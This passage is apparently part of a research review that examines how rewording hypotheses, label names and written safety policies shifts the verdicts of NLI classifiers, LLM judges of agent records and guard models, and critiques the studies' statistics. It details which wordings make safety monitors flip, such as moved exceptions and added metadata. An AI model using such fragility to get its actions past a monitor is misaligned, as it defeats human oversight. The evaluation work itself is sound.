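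### Small paraphrases in hate-speech detection

The experiment closest to a safety filter comes from *An Exploration of Zero-Shot Natural Language Inference-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Yuzbashyan, Banar and colleagues, 2023). It tested 111 hand-written hypotheses with three models on four collections of online comments and test sentences. The models scored each hypothesis independently, with a cut-off of 0.5.

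For one pairing, the model Flan-T5 on 2,095 Facebook comments about migrants and LGBT people, the paper lists the macro F1 of some near-identical hypotheses. Four pairs differ only in whether the hypothesis begins with "This text" or "It":

| Hypothesis | With "This text" | With "It" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ... contains hateful content | 71.80 | 65.76 | −6.04 |
| ... contains xenophobic content | 66.75 | 52.98 | −13.77 |
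| ... contains racist content | 66.49 | 63.12 | −3.37 |
| ... is racist | 67.91 | 69.14 | +1.23 |

Of the changes in these experiments, this is about the closest to a pure change of wording. "It" can only refer to the comment, and it's hard to imagine a comment that one version should flag and the other shouldn't. The effect varies too much to support a simple rule such as "avoid pronouns", because "It" did slightly better in the last pair.

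The largest change was a fall in macro F1 from 66.75 to 52.98. If both versions missed hateful comments but never raised a false alarm, that fall would mean about 136 more missed comments out of the 744 hateful ones, or 6.5% of all the comments. The true number of changed verdicts could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score. But Yuzbashyan and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate the problem, so the average paraphrase probably changes the score less.

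Some of their paraphrases are less close in meaning. "This text is xenophobic" scored 55.78, 11 points below "This text contains xenophobic content". A comment that quotes a xenophobic slogan to condemn it contains xenophobic content without being xenophobic, so a good classifier should sometimes accept one statement and reject the other.

Some of the highest-scoring hypotheses named the wrong kind of hatred. When Yuzbashyan and colleagues tested Flan-T5 only on comments about migrants, the best hypothesis in a set naming specific kinds of hatred was "This text is misandric", meaning hostile to men, with an F1 of 75.11. "This text is hostile to migrants" reached 61.59. On comments about LGBT people, "This text is racist" scored highest. An operator who chose the label with the highest score would be filtering hatred of migrants with a written rule about hostility to men. The filter might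 work on similar comments, but nobody could predict its behaviour on new ones by reading the rule, and editing the rule to change that behaviour would be guesswork.

Choosing the best of many hypotheses on the same texts used for testing, as was done here, also inflates the reported performance. Suppose all 111 hypotheses were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. The best score would then be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time on 860 tweets, the size of the smallest dataset, one standard error is 1.4 percentage points, so the inflation would be about 3.4 points. The actual inflation is probably lower, since the hypotheses were tested on the same texts and their errors overlap.

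That is still large enough to matter for one of Yuzbashyan and colleagues' main claims, that the zero-shot method beats conventional classifiers trained on a different dataset. On those 860 tweets, Flan-T5 with its best hypothesis led the strongest of these classifiers by 4.9 points (78.45 against 73.60), and selecting the best hypothesis could account for much of that lead. The other two zero-shot models scored slightly below that classifier even with their best hypotheses. A fair comparison would require choosing the hypothesis on one set of texts and testing it on another.

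### Templates that suit one model

Yuzbashyan and colleagues also tested whether a good hypothesis stays good when the model or dataset changes. They found that the 111 scores correlated more strongly for one model on two datasets than for two models on one dataset. They recommend keeping a successful hypothesis when the texts change, but looking for a new one when the model changes.

The emotion experiments seem to show the reverse, because the best template depended on the texts and was the same for every model. However, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues compared four very different formulations on texts with very different styles and labels. Among 111 descriptions of the same broad category, the remaining differences may have more to do with how each model responds to particular words.

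Ghilene, Niaouri and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*, found an extreme example. They used the template "this text contains {label} speech", with labels such as "hate" or "offensive", and changed only the verb. They tried 19 verbs with four NLI models and averaged F1 over a collection of datasets of abusive posts. Five of the verbs show the range:

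| Verb | RoBERTa | BART | mDeBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 45.7 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 40.9 |
| has | 41.1 | 32.5 | 12.9 | 39.3 |
| supports | 22.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 |
| discusses | 34.8 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| questions | 32.6 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 28.6 |

The gap between a model's best and worst verb was 23 points for RoBERTa, 17 for BART, 26 for mDeBERTa and 12 for XLM-RoBERTa. RoBERTa did best with "contains" and worst with "supports", and BART did the reverse.

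Most of these verbs are not interchangeable. A text that questions hate speech is nearly the opposite of one that supports it, and a news report can discuss hate speech without containing any. A classifier that followed the meaning should do much better with "contains" than with "questions", yet BART did 14 points worse with "contains". "Contains" and "has" are the closest in meaning, and switching between them changed F1 by 4.6 points for RoBERTa, 4.9 for BART, 1.6 for XLM-RoBERTa and 17.6 for mDeBERTa. The range of about 20 points that Ghilene and colleagues report therefore overstates the effect of a careful rewording on most of these models, though the change for mDeBERTa was close to it.

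The label for harmless posts mattered too. The datasets call this category "neither", which makes sense to a human labeller who has just read the other options. In the template, it becomes "this text contains neither speech", which gives the model nothing to test. Ghilene and colleagues got their best results with "neutral speech" and noticeably low ones with "neither", though they don't publish the figures. When a classifier scores labels against each other, a badly named harmless category can distort the result for every text.

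In the same paper, Ghilene and colleagues hid the words in each post that were most similar in meaning to the label and ran the classifiers again. Averaged over 12 datasets, macro F1 fell by 3.7 points for BART and 1.1 for RoBERTa. This counts against the strongest version of the word-matching theory, because the drop should have been far larger if the models only looked for words close to "hate" or "offensive". The models may still have matched other words, such as slurs or the names of groups, that are associated with abuse without resembling the label.

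Ghilene and colleagues then compared each model, using its best verb, with trained classifiers on the same datasets. The comparison has the same selection problem as the hate-speech experiment, but to a lesser degree, because they chose among 19 templates by each template's average over many posts.

### Rankings based on a single wording

The models in these experiments are old. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compares 38 models on 22 English datasets and includes three newer types of model as alternatives to the NLI classifier. An embedding model turns the text and each label description into separate lists of numbers and picks the description whose numbers are closest to the text's. A reranker, which search engines use to sort results by relevance, treats the text as a query and the descriptions as documents. A general language model gets the descriptions as lettered options in a multiple-choice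 question, and the most probable letter is its answer. The language models have at most 12 billion parameters because the benchmark is for fast, cheap classifiers.

The best model in each group had the following average macro F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show two of the datasets closest to a safety filter, in which the model has to recognise toxic comments and threats on Wikipedia's discussion pages:

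| Type | Best model | All datasets | Toxic comments | Threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Language model | Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Embedding model | gte-large-en-v1.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| NLI classifier | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Aarab took the label descriptions from an earlier project and used the same ones for every model, without adjusting them to any dataset. On Amazon reviews, for example, the options are "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive" and the same sentence with "negative". This means nobody picked the wording that made a particular model look good. The ranking is a reasonable guide for someone who intends to write one sensible description per label and not try others.

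The benchmark can't be used to find the model least sensitive to wording, because it has only one wording per dataset. A model could rank first and still change its answer on one text in ten when someone rewrites a label. The ranking itself might also change with a different wording. In the experiment with verbs, RoBERTa beat BART by 18 points with "contains" and lost to it by 22 points with "supports", so a benchmark that used only one of these verbs would have missed the reversal.

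Averaging over 22 datasets somewhat reduces the effect of wording on the ranking, because a description that happens to suit one model on one dataset may suit another model on the next. Aarab also repeated the comparison on eight tasks from another benchmark, MTEB, and got a similar ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would mean the same order). But three of those tasks appear in both benchmarks, and the check tested the effect of changing the datasets rather than the wording.

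Some individual results suggest the wording matters a good deal. On the threats dataset, bart-large-mnli, the Facebook model that many NLI filters use, classified only 8% of the comments correctly. Because there were two labels, reversing every answer would have raised its accuracy to about 92%. Its macro F1 was also 0.08, as one would expect from a classifier that calls almost every comment a threat when few of them are. A strong bias towards one of the two descriptions would explain this, and a different description might remove most of it. Aarab leaves better label descriptions to future work, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the low score was due to the model or the sentence it had to test.

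## Experiments that reword a rule and keep its meaning

The main evidence on how rewording a written safety policy affects verdicts is a study by Weng and colleagues of language models that judge software agents. The researchers avoided the two main weaknesses of the NLI experiments by counting verdict flips record by record and having people certify that the reworded policies were equivalent.

### Records, judges and policy

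The records come from two public collections. ASSEBench, which *AgentAuditor* (2025) introduced, has 2,293 records of agents at work. *DRAFT* (2026) describes them as covering 15 types of risk in 29 kinds of application. R-Judge has 571 records with one human label each. Weng and colleagues drew 300 records from the safety part of ASSEBench and 200 from R-Judge. Half of the ASSEBench sample was clear, meaning the strict and lenient human labels agreed, and half was ambiguous. Only about a tenth of ASSEBench is ambiguous, so the sample has a much larger share of hard cases than the full collection.

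Four of the judges were small, cheap models of the kind companies use to check large volumes of agent activity. Weng and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on all 500 records, Gemini 3 Flash on 300, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 200 each. They later ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, on 200.

Under the policy's six rules, an agent's behaviour was unsafe if it helped with illegal activity, enabled fraud, gave instructions for causing harm, shared user data without authorization, failed to refuse a clearly unethical request, or took a consequential step that the user had not verified. Each judge had to return its verdict and a short reason in JSON. It read each record three times with the original policy and once with each of five rewritten versions.

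### Five kinds of rewriting

A model that was not one of the judges, GPT-5.4-thinking, wrote the new versions. Take an invented rule, "The agent must not delete a file unless the user has confirmed the deletion." The five kinds of rewriting would change it roughly as follows:

| Kind | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|
| Syntax | Unless the user has confirmed the deletion, a file must not be deleted by the agent. |
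| Synonyms | The agent is forbidden to erase a file unless the user has confirmed the erasure. |
| Moved exception | Once the user has confirmed the deletion, deleting a file is acceptable. Without that confirmation, it is a violation. |
| Weakened obligation | The agent should avoid deleting a file unless the user seems to want it deleted. |
| Reversed framing | The agent handles files properly when it gets confirmation before deleting them. Deleting without confirmation suggests unsafe behaviour. |

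Weng and colleagues treat the first three kinds as equivalent to the original, while the weakened rule permits some deletions that the original forbids. Reversed framing describes the same good and bad behaviour but starts with the good. Weng and colleagues argue that this can change which verdict a judge should favour when a record leaves out whether the user confirmed.

The three annotators certified the rewrites by marking each of the six aspects of meaning as preserved, weakened or broken. On the first attempt, they unanimously passed 97% of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, and the generator rewrote the others until they passed. They also marked 30% of the versions meant to weaken or reverse the meaning as fully equivalent, so those two groups contain both real and negligible changes in meaning.

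This certification is much stricter than the usual practice. In *PReMISE* (2026), for example, a model was told to reword grading criteria while keeping their exact meaning, and the new text went straight to the judge. However, Weng and colleagues' annotation count is hard to reconcile with their statement that every rewrite in the main analysis was certified. They report 500 first-round annotations, but five rewrites for each of 500 records make 2,500 pairs. They have published the annotators' records, so other researchers can check.

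### How many verdicts flipped

The excess flip rates for the three equivalent kinds, in percentage points above rerun noise, were:

| Judge | Records used | Syntax | Synonyms | Moved exception | All three | Rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
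| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 0 or less | 0 or less | 0 or less | −0.8 | 6.3 |

The pooled excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and Gemini. Weng and colleagues had decided in advance that an excess above 5 points would matter in practice, and only Gemini's pooled excess was above that threshold.

The raw flip rates, which include rerun noise, are 7.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 4.3% for Claude Haiku. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips would have happened without any rewording, so the almost twofold difference in raw rates is not a reliable comparison of the models' sensitivity to wording.

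The subtraction probably removes too much for the noisier judges, though. Weng and colleagues take the majority verdict of the three reruns as the judge's original verdict, but they measure rerun noise by comparing single runs with each other, and a majority varies less than a single run. Suppose a judge calls a record unsafe 10% of the time, whatever the wording. Two single runs disagree 18% of the time, while a new run disagrees with the majority of three earlier runs only about 12% of the time. If reworded verdicts are compared with the majority, the measured excess is about −6 points, even though the wording had no effect.

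Noise alone produces between half and all of the pairwise rate, depending on how uncertain the judge is. The real excess could therefore be from 1.1 to 4.5 points for GPT-5.4-mini, and from −0.8 to just over 2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. This uncertainty about noise makes almost no difference for Claude Haiku and Gemini, whose noise is low. It would also explain why a separate test in the same paper found that the odds of a flip for GPT-5.4-mini were 2.38 times higher under a rewording than on a rerun, even though its excess flip rate wasn't significant. GPT-5.6 Sol looks steadier than the small judges, but wording may still have a small effect on it.

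Moving the exception caused the most excess flips for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. Weng and colleagues call sensitivity to this change a universal weakness, but that overstates the result, because Gemini flipped more often when only the syntax changed. To see whether moved exceptions accounted for the whole problem, they removed those rewrites and sorted the remaining flips again. Between 15% and 34% of these were on clear records and followed a change of syntax or synonyms.

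In one such flip, an agent had retrieved material from a public health website and republished it, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek returned "safe" on all three reruns and again when only the syntax changed. Its explanation called the work harmless paraphrasing of public information. When synonyms replaced some of the policy's words, it returned "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent had not checked the copyright terms. It also returned "unsafe" when the exception was moved to the front, on the grounds that the agent had broken the rule on private information, although the material was public.

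Weng and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "is prohibited from" prompts a stricter reading, and that an exception placed first becomes the main test the judge applies. This explanation fits this record, but they proposed it after seeing the result. In another of their examples, the same change of verb had the opposite effect. Claude Haiku labelled an agent unsafe for trying to collect a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms, but switched to "safe" when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not".

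### Replies that software could not read

Gemini's figure has a second, much higher version, 26.6%, because many of its replies were not valid JSON. For 55 of its 300 records, Weng and colleagues could not calculate rerun noise at all, which left 245 records and 735 pairs of original and equivalent wording. In 153 of those pairs, the reply to the reworded policy was unreadable. The 7.6% comes from the other 582 pairs. Counting each unreadable reply as a flip gives

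(582 × 0.076 + 153 × 0.989) / 735 = 0.266,

where 0.989 is one flip minus the rerun noise of 1.1%.

About 21 of the 26.6 points therefore come from unreadable replies. Weng and colleagues call the 26.6% figure the worst case, but it omits the 55 records dropped at the start. Counting those as flips too would raise the figure to about 40%.

An unreadable reply is a failure for anyone running a filter, but it differs from a changed verdict, and an operator can usually fix it by retrying or enforcing an output format. Weng and colleagues retried up to twice. They did not enforce a format because Gemini's interface accepted the setting but still returned ordinary prose, so the judges would not have been tested under the same conditions. The 7.6% figure is the better estimate of how rewording affects Gemini's verdicts, though the records Gemini could not answer properly may have been unusual.

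### Irrelevant metadata

In another test, Weng and colleagues kept the rules unchanged and added document metadata, such as a version number, a review date or an evaluator's ID. On 200 ASSEBench records, this changed 10.5% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, 5.0% for DeepSeek, 3.5% for Claude Haiku and 2.5% for Gemini.

These are raw flip rates. Subtracting each judge's rerun noise from the main experiment leaves about 3.7, 0, 2.8 and 1.4 points, so most of GPT-5.4-mini's flips and perhaps all of DeepSeek's could be noise. The direction of the flips is better evidence of an effect. Across the four judges, 35 of the 43 changed verdicts went from "safe" to "unsafe", and there is no obvious reason for noise to favour that direction. Judges may treat version numbers and audit logs as signs of a strict policy.

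### Different judges, records and policies

Different judges rarely flipped on the same records. Weng and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of records that flipped for both judges by the number that flipped for either. It was below 0.20 for every pair of judges and below 0.05 for two pairs. For comparison, if 10% of records flipped for one judge and 20% for another independently, 2% would flip for both and 28% for either, giving an overlap of 0.07. The results suggest that judges have few fragile records in common, so an operator who had found the fragile records for one judge would have to search again after switching to another.

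The size of the effect also varied from one experiment to the next. Weng and colleagues collected the main data a second time with six reruns per record, tried 150 longer records from a collection called ATBench, and wrote a second policy based on ASSEBench's own list of risks. The pooled excess flip rates, in percentage points, were:

| Judge | Main study | Repeat | ATBench | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
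| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 6.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

DeepSeek is the only judge with a stable result, at 3 to 4 points throughout, and moving the exception had the largest effect on it every time. Gemini looked by far the most sensitive in the main study, but in the repeat its excess fell by more than half and its rerun noise rose from 1.1% to 4.6%. The provider may have updated the model between the two runs. Either way, Weng and colleagues' description of Gemini as "uniformly fragile" fits the main study's measurements better than the model in general.

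GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four small judges under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second. Part of this reversal comes from the choice of records, because the test of the second policy used only ASSEBench. On ASSEBench records under the first policy, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek were nearly tied at 3.2, 3.6 and 3.6 points. Claude Haiku's rerun noise also rose from 0.7% under the first policy to 7.6% under the second, so subtracting that noise may have hidden several points in its low second-policy figure. Still, someone choosing a judge can't rely on a ranking from another policy, and Weng and colleagues recommend testing the policy that will be used.

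### When the policy really changes

As a control against judges that ignore the policy, Weng and colleagues wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six risks. The strict one uses phrases like "no exceptions" and tells the judge to return "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient one asks for clear and significant violations and tells the judge to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. On 200 records, replacing the strict policy with the lenient one had these effects:

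| Judge | Verdicts flipped | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe | Flipped, clear records | Flipped, ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 | 30.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol flipped on 59.0% of the records, always from "unsafe" to "safe". All five judges therefore use the policy they receive.

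The figures reported by Weng and colleagues don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" and cannot tell them apart. After subtracting rerun noise from all rates, the change of policy flipped about 55% of verdicts for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku, 66% for DeepSeek and 34% for Gemini. Those rates are between 4 and 50 times the same judges' pooled rate under equivalent rewordings, and from 3 to 20 times the rate under the one equivalent rewording that affected each judge most. The two effects come close only for Gemini, and only if every unreadable reply counts as a flip.

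The claim is better supported for small changes in meaning. Weakening the obligation produced an excess of 1.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.9 for Claude Haiku, −2.5 for DeepSeek and 6.1 for Gemini, which is no more than some equivalent rewordings produced. An operator who softens "must not" to "should avoid" may therefore see little more change than one who only tidies the prose. But nobody labelled the records under the weakened policy, so the number of verdicts that should have changed is unknown and may have been small.

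A judge that applied the human labellers' strict and lenient standards correctly would not flip on any clear record. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 88 of the 150 clear records and DeepSeek on 102, and each flip means that the judge disagreed with the human label under one of the two policies. Weng and colleagues treat the somewhat higher flip rates on ambiguous records as a sign that the judges behave sensibly, but the high rates on clear records are harder to explain.

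The lenient policy may have been far more lenient than the standard the human labellers used. For instance, it permits sharing user data unless the agent has clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient or the disclosure causes significant harm. The judges may also have overreacted to the general instruction to lean towards "safe". In either case, flips that all go in the expected direction are weak evidence of careful reading, because a judge that called every record unsafe under the strict policy and safe under the lenient one would produce the same pattern.

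A judge's default standards may also fit one policy better than the other. *AgentAuditor* reports that Claude 3.5 did notably worse against ASSEBench's lenient labels than against its strict ones, while GPT-4.1 did better against the lenient labels, by 10.3 percentage points. A judge that is lenient by default has fewer "unsafe" verdicts that can flip when the policy is relaxed, so a low flip rate in this control doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is less sensitive to the policy.

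### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score from 0 to 1. It starts at 1 and subtracts for three faults:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U)).

E is the pooled excess flip rate under equivalent rewordings, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe". U is the share of a judge's flips, across all five kinds of rewriting, that occur on clear records under an equivalent rewording. Weng and colleagues call these flips unreasonable. They chose the weights by judgement. They chose the factor of 5 so that the worst result, for Gemini with its unreadable replies counted as flips, would be near zero.

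For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, D is 0.992 and U is 0.18. The three deductions are 0.0044, 0.0024 and 0.054, which add up to 0.061. Multiplying by five gives 0.30, so the score is 0.70, or "moderate" on the accompanying scale. For GPT-5.6 Sol, E counts as 0 and D is 1, so neither adds a deduction. U is 0.31, which gives a deduction of 5 × 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.465 and a score of about 0.54, or "fragile". The larger model scores well below the smaller one only because of U, since it had no measured excess flips and a perfect result on direction.

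That would be reasonable if U measured only flips caused by rewording, but the appendices define it as a share of all observed flips, without subtracting rerun noise. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis with six reruns, which gave a steadier original verdict for each record. But a random flip under a reworded policy still counted as unreasonable if the record was clear.

If random flips fall evenly across records and rewritings, the expected value of U from noise alone is 30% in the samples of 200 records. Three of the five kinds of rewriting are equivalent and 100 of the 200 records are clear, which gives 3/5 × 100/200. Of the other records, 50 are ambiguous and 50 come from R-Judge, which has no second label. GPT-5.4-mini's sample had 150 clear records out of 500, so its expected value is 18%.

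| Judge | Clear records | U expected from evenly spread noise | U reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 150 of 500 | 18% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 of 200 | 30% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 of 200 | 30% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 of 200 | 30% | 31% |

Three of the four values are very close to what an even spread would produce. DeepSeek's is higher, but in the repeat it was 29% with three reruns and 32% with six. The calculation assumes that flips on R-Judge records count towards the total. If they don't, the expected values rise to 30% for GPT-5.4-mini and 40% for the others, which makes the reported values look even less concerning.

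So U mostly depends on how many clear records each judge was given. A judge whose flips were all evenly spread noise would score 0.55 on the sample of 200 and 0.73 on the sample of 500. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.54 on the smaller sample, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70 on the larger one. The gap between them is therefore no reason to prefer the smaller model, and on this evidence it is wrong to call GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile".

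A nearly perfect judge can also score badly. Suppose a judge flips once in the experiment, at random, on a clear record under an equivalent rewording. Its only flip is unreasonable, so U is 1, the deduction is 1.5 and the score is 0. A second judge that flips a hundred times, evenly spread, would score about 0.55.

Weng and colleagues also publish the excess flip rate on clear records under equivalent rewordings, which does not have these defects. For Gemini, it is about 6.5 points when only readable replies count, roughly twice the rate of the other small judges. Replacing U with this rate would make the score depend on how rewording affected the verdicts.

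The score comes with a reporting form called a Judge Card, which is more useful than the score itself because readers can compare judges on the items that matter to them. The card lists the model version and test date, the policy and records, the settings and output format, the number of reruns and their noise, the excess flip rate for each kind of rewriting, the strict-to-lenient results by direction, and the number of unreadable replies. The version and date matter because Gemini's results changed substantially between two collections.

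### Larger effects in judges of quality

Experiments outside safety have found much greater sensitivity. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that rate the quality of dialogues, answers and summaries, each with an original instruction and four rewordings. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 on identical reruns and averaged 0.40 across the rewordings.

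For verdicts with two options, kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the flip rate to the rate of disagreement expected by chance. If a judge uses both options equally often, the chance rate is one half, so a kappa of 0.40 corresponds to a flip rate of 30%. In the main safety study, equivalent rewordings flipped between 4% and 9% of verdicts. The conversion is rough because many of the quality ratings used 5- or 10-point scales, but the difference is too large for the scales to explain.

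This is partly because the rewordings were looser. One instruction asks whether a response is understandable, and its rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense legal explanation can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. On average, annotators rated the pairs of instructions 76 out of 100 for requiring the same task, a much lower bar than unanimous agreement on six aspects of meaning. The questions were also more subjective. Kappa averaged 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue and 0.69 for whether the evidence supports an answer. A concrete safety rule is more like the question about evidence.

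People given the same rewordings did better than the models, so loose wording doesn't fully explain the models' results. Subasic and colleagues had ten annotators rate 650 items under the different instructions, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.80. No one has published a similar human baseline for reworded safety policies. Such a baseline would help show how many of the remaining flips a careful moderator would also make.

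*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a cleaner way to hold meaning fixed. Its judges rated texts on a numbered scale with a description for each level. The experiment reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so the description of the highest number now belonged to the lowest, and then converted the ratings back to the original scale. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would agree with its earlier ratings as often after the reversal as on an identical rerun. Agreement was no higher after the reversal than on a rerun in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the paper concludes that none of the judges was fully immune to the change. Agreement on identical reruns ranged from 0.643 to 0.977, so without a correction for this noise, the least consistent judges would have seemed highly sensitive to numbering even if they were not.

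### Longer policies and specialised guard models

The main safety study used one short policy in English, and even the second policy was brief compared with a large platform's rulebooks. Wording may matter more in longer rules. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded texts under an original rubric, a reworded one and one with its criteria in reverse order. Grading methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to shift more than methods that processed the rubric or the scores further, and this gap was smaller where the rubric was short and simple. Human certification also takes more work as policies grow, because annotators have to compare every clause, its exceptions and its effect on the others.

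Weng and colleagues asked for a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" on a complete record of an agent's work. A guardrail in a chat product usually reads one prompt or one reply, and may return a category or a score that the operator compares with a threshold. A shift in the score that leaves the verdict unchanged would not count as a flip in this study, but it could change what happens to a message if the score crosses the operator's threshold.

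All five judges were also general-purpose models, so the results don't show whether models trained specifically for moderation, such as Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, would flip more or less often. The change from strict to lenient policy would be an especially important control for a guard model trained mostly on one list of categories.

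## Experiments that change what a rule says

A judge that ignores its policy gives the same verdicts however the policy is worded, so researchers also need to change what a rule means and check that the verdicts follow. For this check, they need to know the correct verdict on each text under both rules. If they only count changes, a judge that should change 15 of 100 verdicts but changes the wrong 15 will appear to have followed the new rule.

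### A new list of categories for Llama Guard

In an early experiment from 2023, Inan and colleagues changed the categories in Llama Guard's prompt. They tested it on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories, and scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's plus descriptions and two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own moderation model scored 0.856.

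Inan and colleagues concluded that prompting is an effective way to adapt the model to a new policy. But the new list alone added only 0.010 to the score, although the two lists differ a good deal. Llama Guard's categories include criminal planning, illegal weapons and controlled substances, and OpenAI's include none of these. A model that followed the new list should have stopped flagging a request just because it was for illegal drugs. Perhaps few of the 1,680 prompts involved such differences, or perhaps the model kept applying the categories from its training. An overall score isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

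### Thirteen judges and five definitions

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), annotators did not give each text a single verdict. They recorded which of five categories it touched (misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate) and whether its severity was low or high. Neutral information usually counts as low severity. Applying a definition of "unsafe" to these records gives the correct verdict for each text, so the definition can change without anyone labelling the texts again.

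The main collection has 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Under the base definition 310 of them are unsafe, and the safe ones deliberately resemble unsafe ones. Alloula and colleagues also used 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2024, and 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public collection of model replies to unsafe requests. Ten of the 13 judges were general-purpose models, from Tiny Aya, with 3 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other three were guard models: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. Each judge worked under five conditions:

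| Condition | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| No definition | Whatever the judge considers unsafe |
| Base definition | High-severity content in any of the five categories |
| Variant A | As in the base definition, except that all sexual content is unsafe and no self-harm content is |
| Variant B | Any mention of the five categories, even neutral information |
| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

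The question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" is safe under the base definition and variant A but unsafe under variant B.

Removing the base definition barely changed average accuracy, which stayed within about 0.02 on every dataset and was sometimes slightly higher without the definition. Altering the definitions changed verdicts less than it should have. On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average (about 39 prompts), but following the new definitions would have meant changing more than 15% (at least 117 prompts).

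The shortfall may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because a judge that was wrong about a prompt under the base definition may already have the right verdict under the new one and so shouldn't flip. Balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of safe and unsafe texts that a judge gets right) was only 67.2% under the base definition. If the errors were evenly spread, about a third of the expected flips would drop out, leaving roughly 10%. But Alloula and colleagues don't subtract rerun noise, so some of the 5% may be unrelated to the definition. Balanced accuracy also fell to 57.5% under variant A and 54.1% under variant B, where guessing would score 50%, so the judges were clearly not applying the new definitions.

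This seems to conflict with the strict-to-lenient control by Weng and colleagues, in which a change of policy flipped between a third and 70% of verdicts. Their lenient policy included an instruction on which way to lean in doubtful cases, which a judge can follow without attending to individual rules. Variant A gives no such general direction, since it makes one category stricter and another more lenient. Some policies combine both kinds of change, such as the restrictive prompt for a hate-speech moderator in *Alignment Inertia* (2026), which bans slurs regardless of intent and then adds "When in doubt, remove." But the type of instruction can't be the whole explanation, because the judges largely failed to follow variant B even though it shifts every category in the same direction. Weng and colleagues also used different judges and texts.

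Some judges were more steerable than others. Judges that changed more verdicts under variant A also tended to change more under variant B, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.65 across the three datasets. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Rerun noise may account for part of the correlation, because a judge whose verdicts vary between reruns changes more verdicts under any definition. Steerability had no significant relation to accuracy under the base definition, so an operator can't use a judge's agreement with human labels to predict whether it will follow an unusual policy.

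### Learned priors and the rule against ball sports

Alloula and colleagues attribute these results to what a judge learned in training. In their account, a judge first estimates z, the category and severity of a text's content. It then combines the stated rule with a learned prior, π(y | z), the probability that such content deserves the verdict y.

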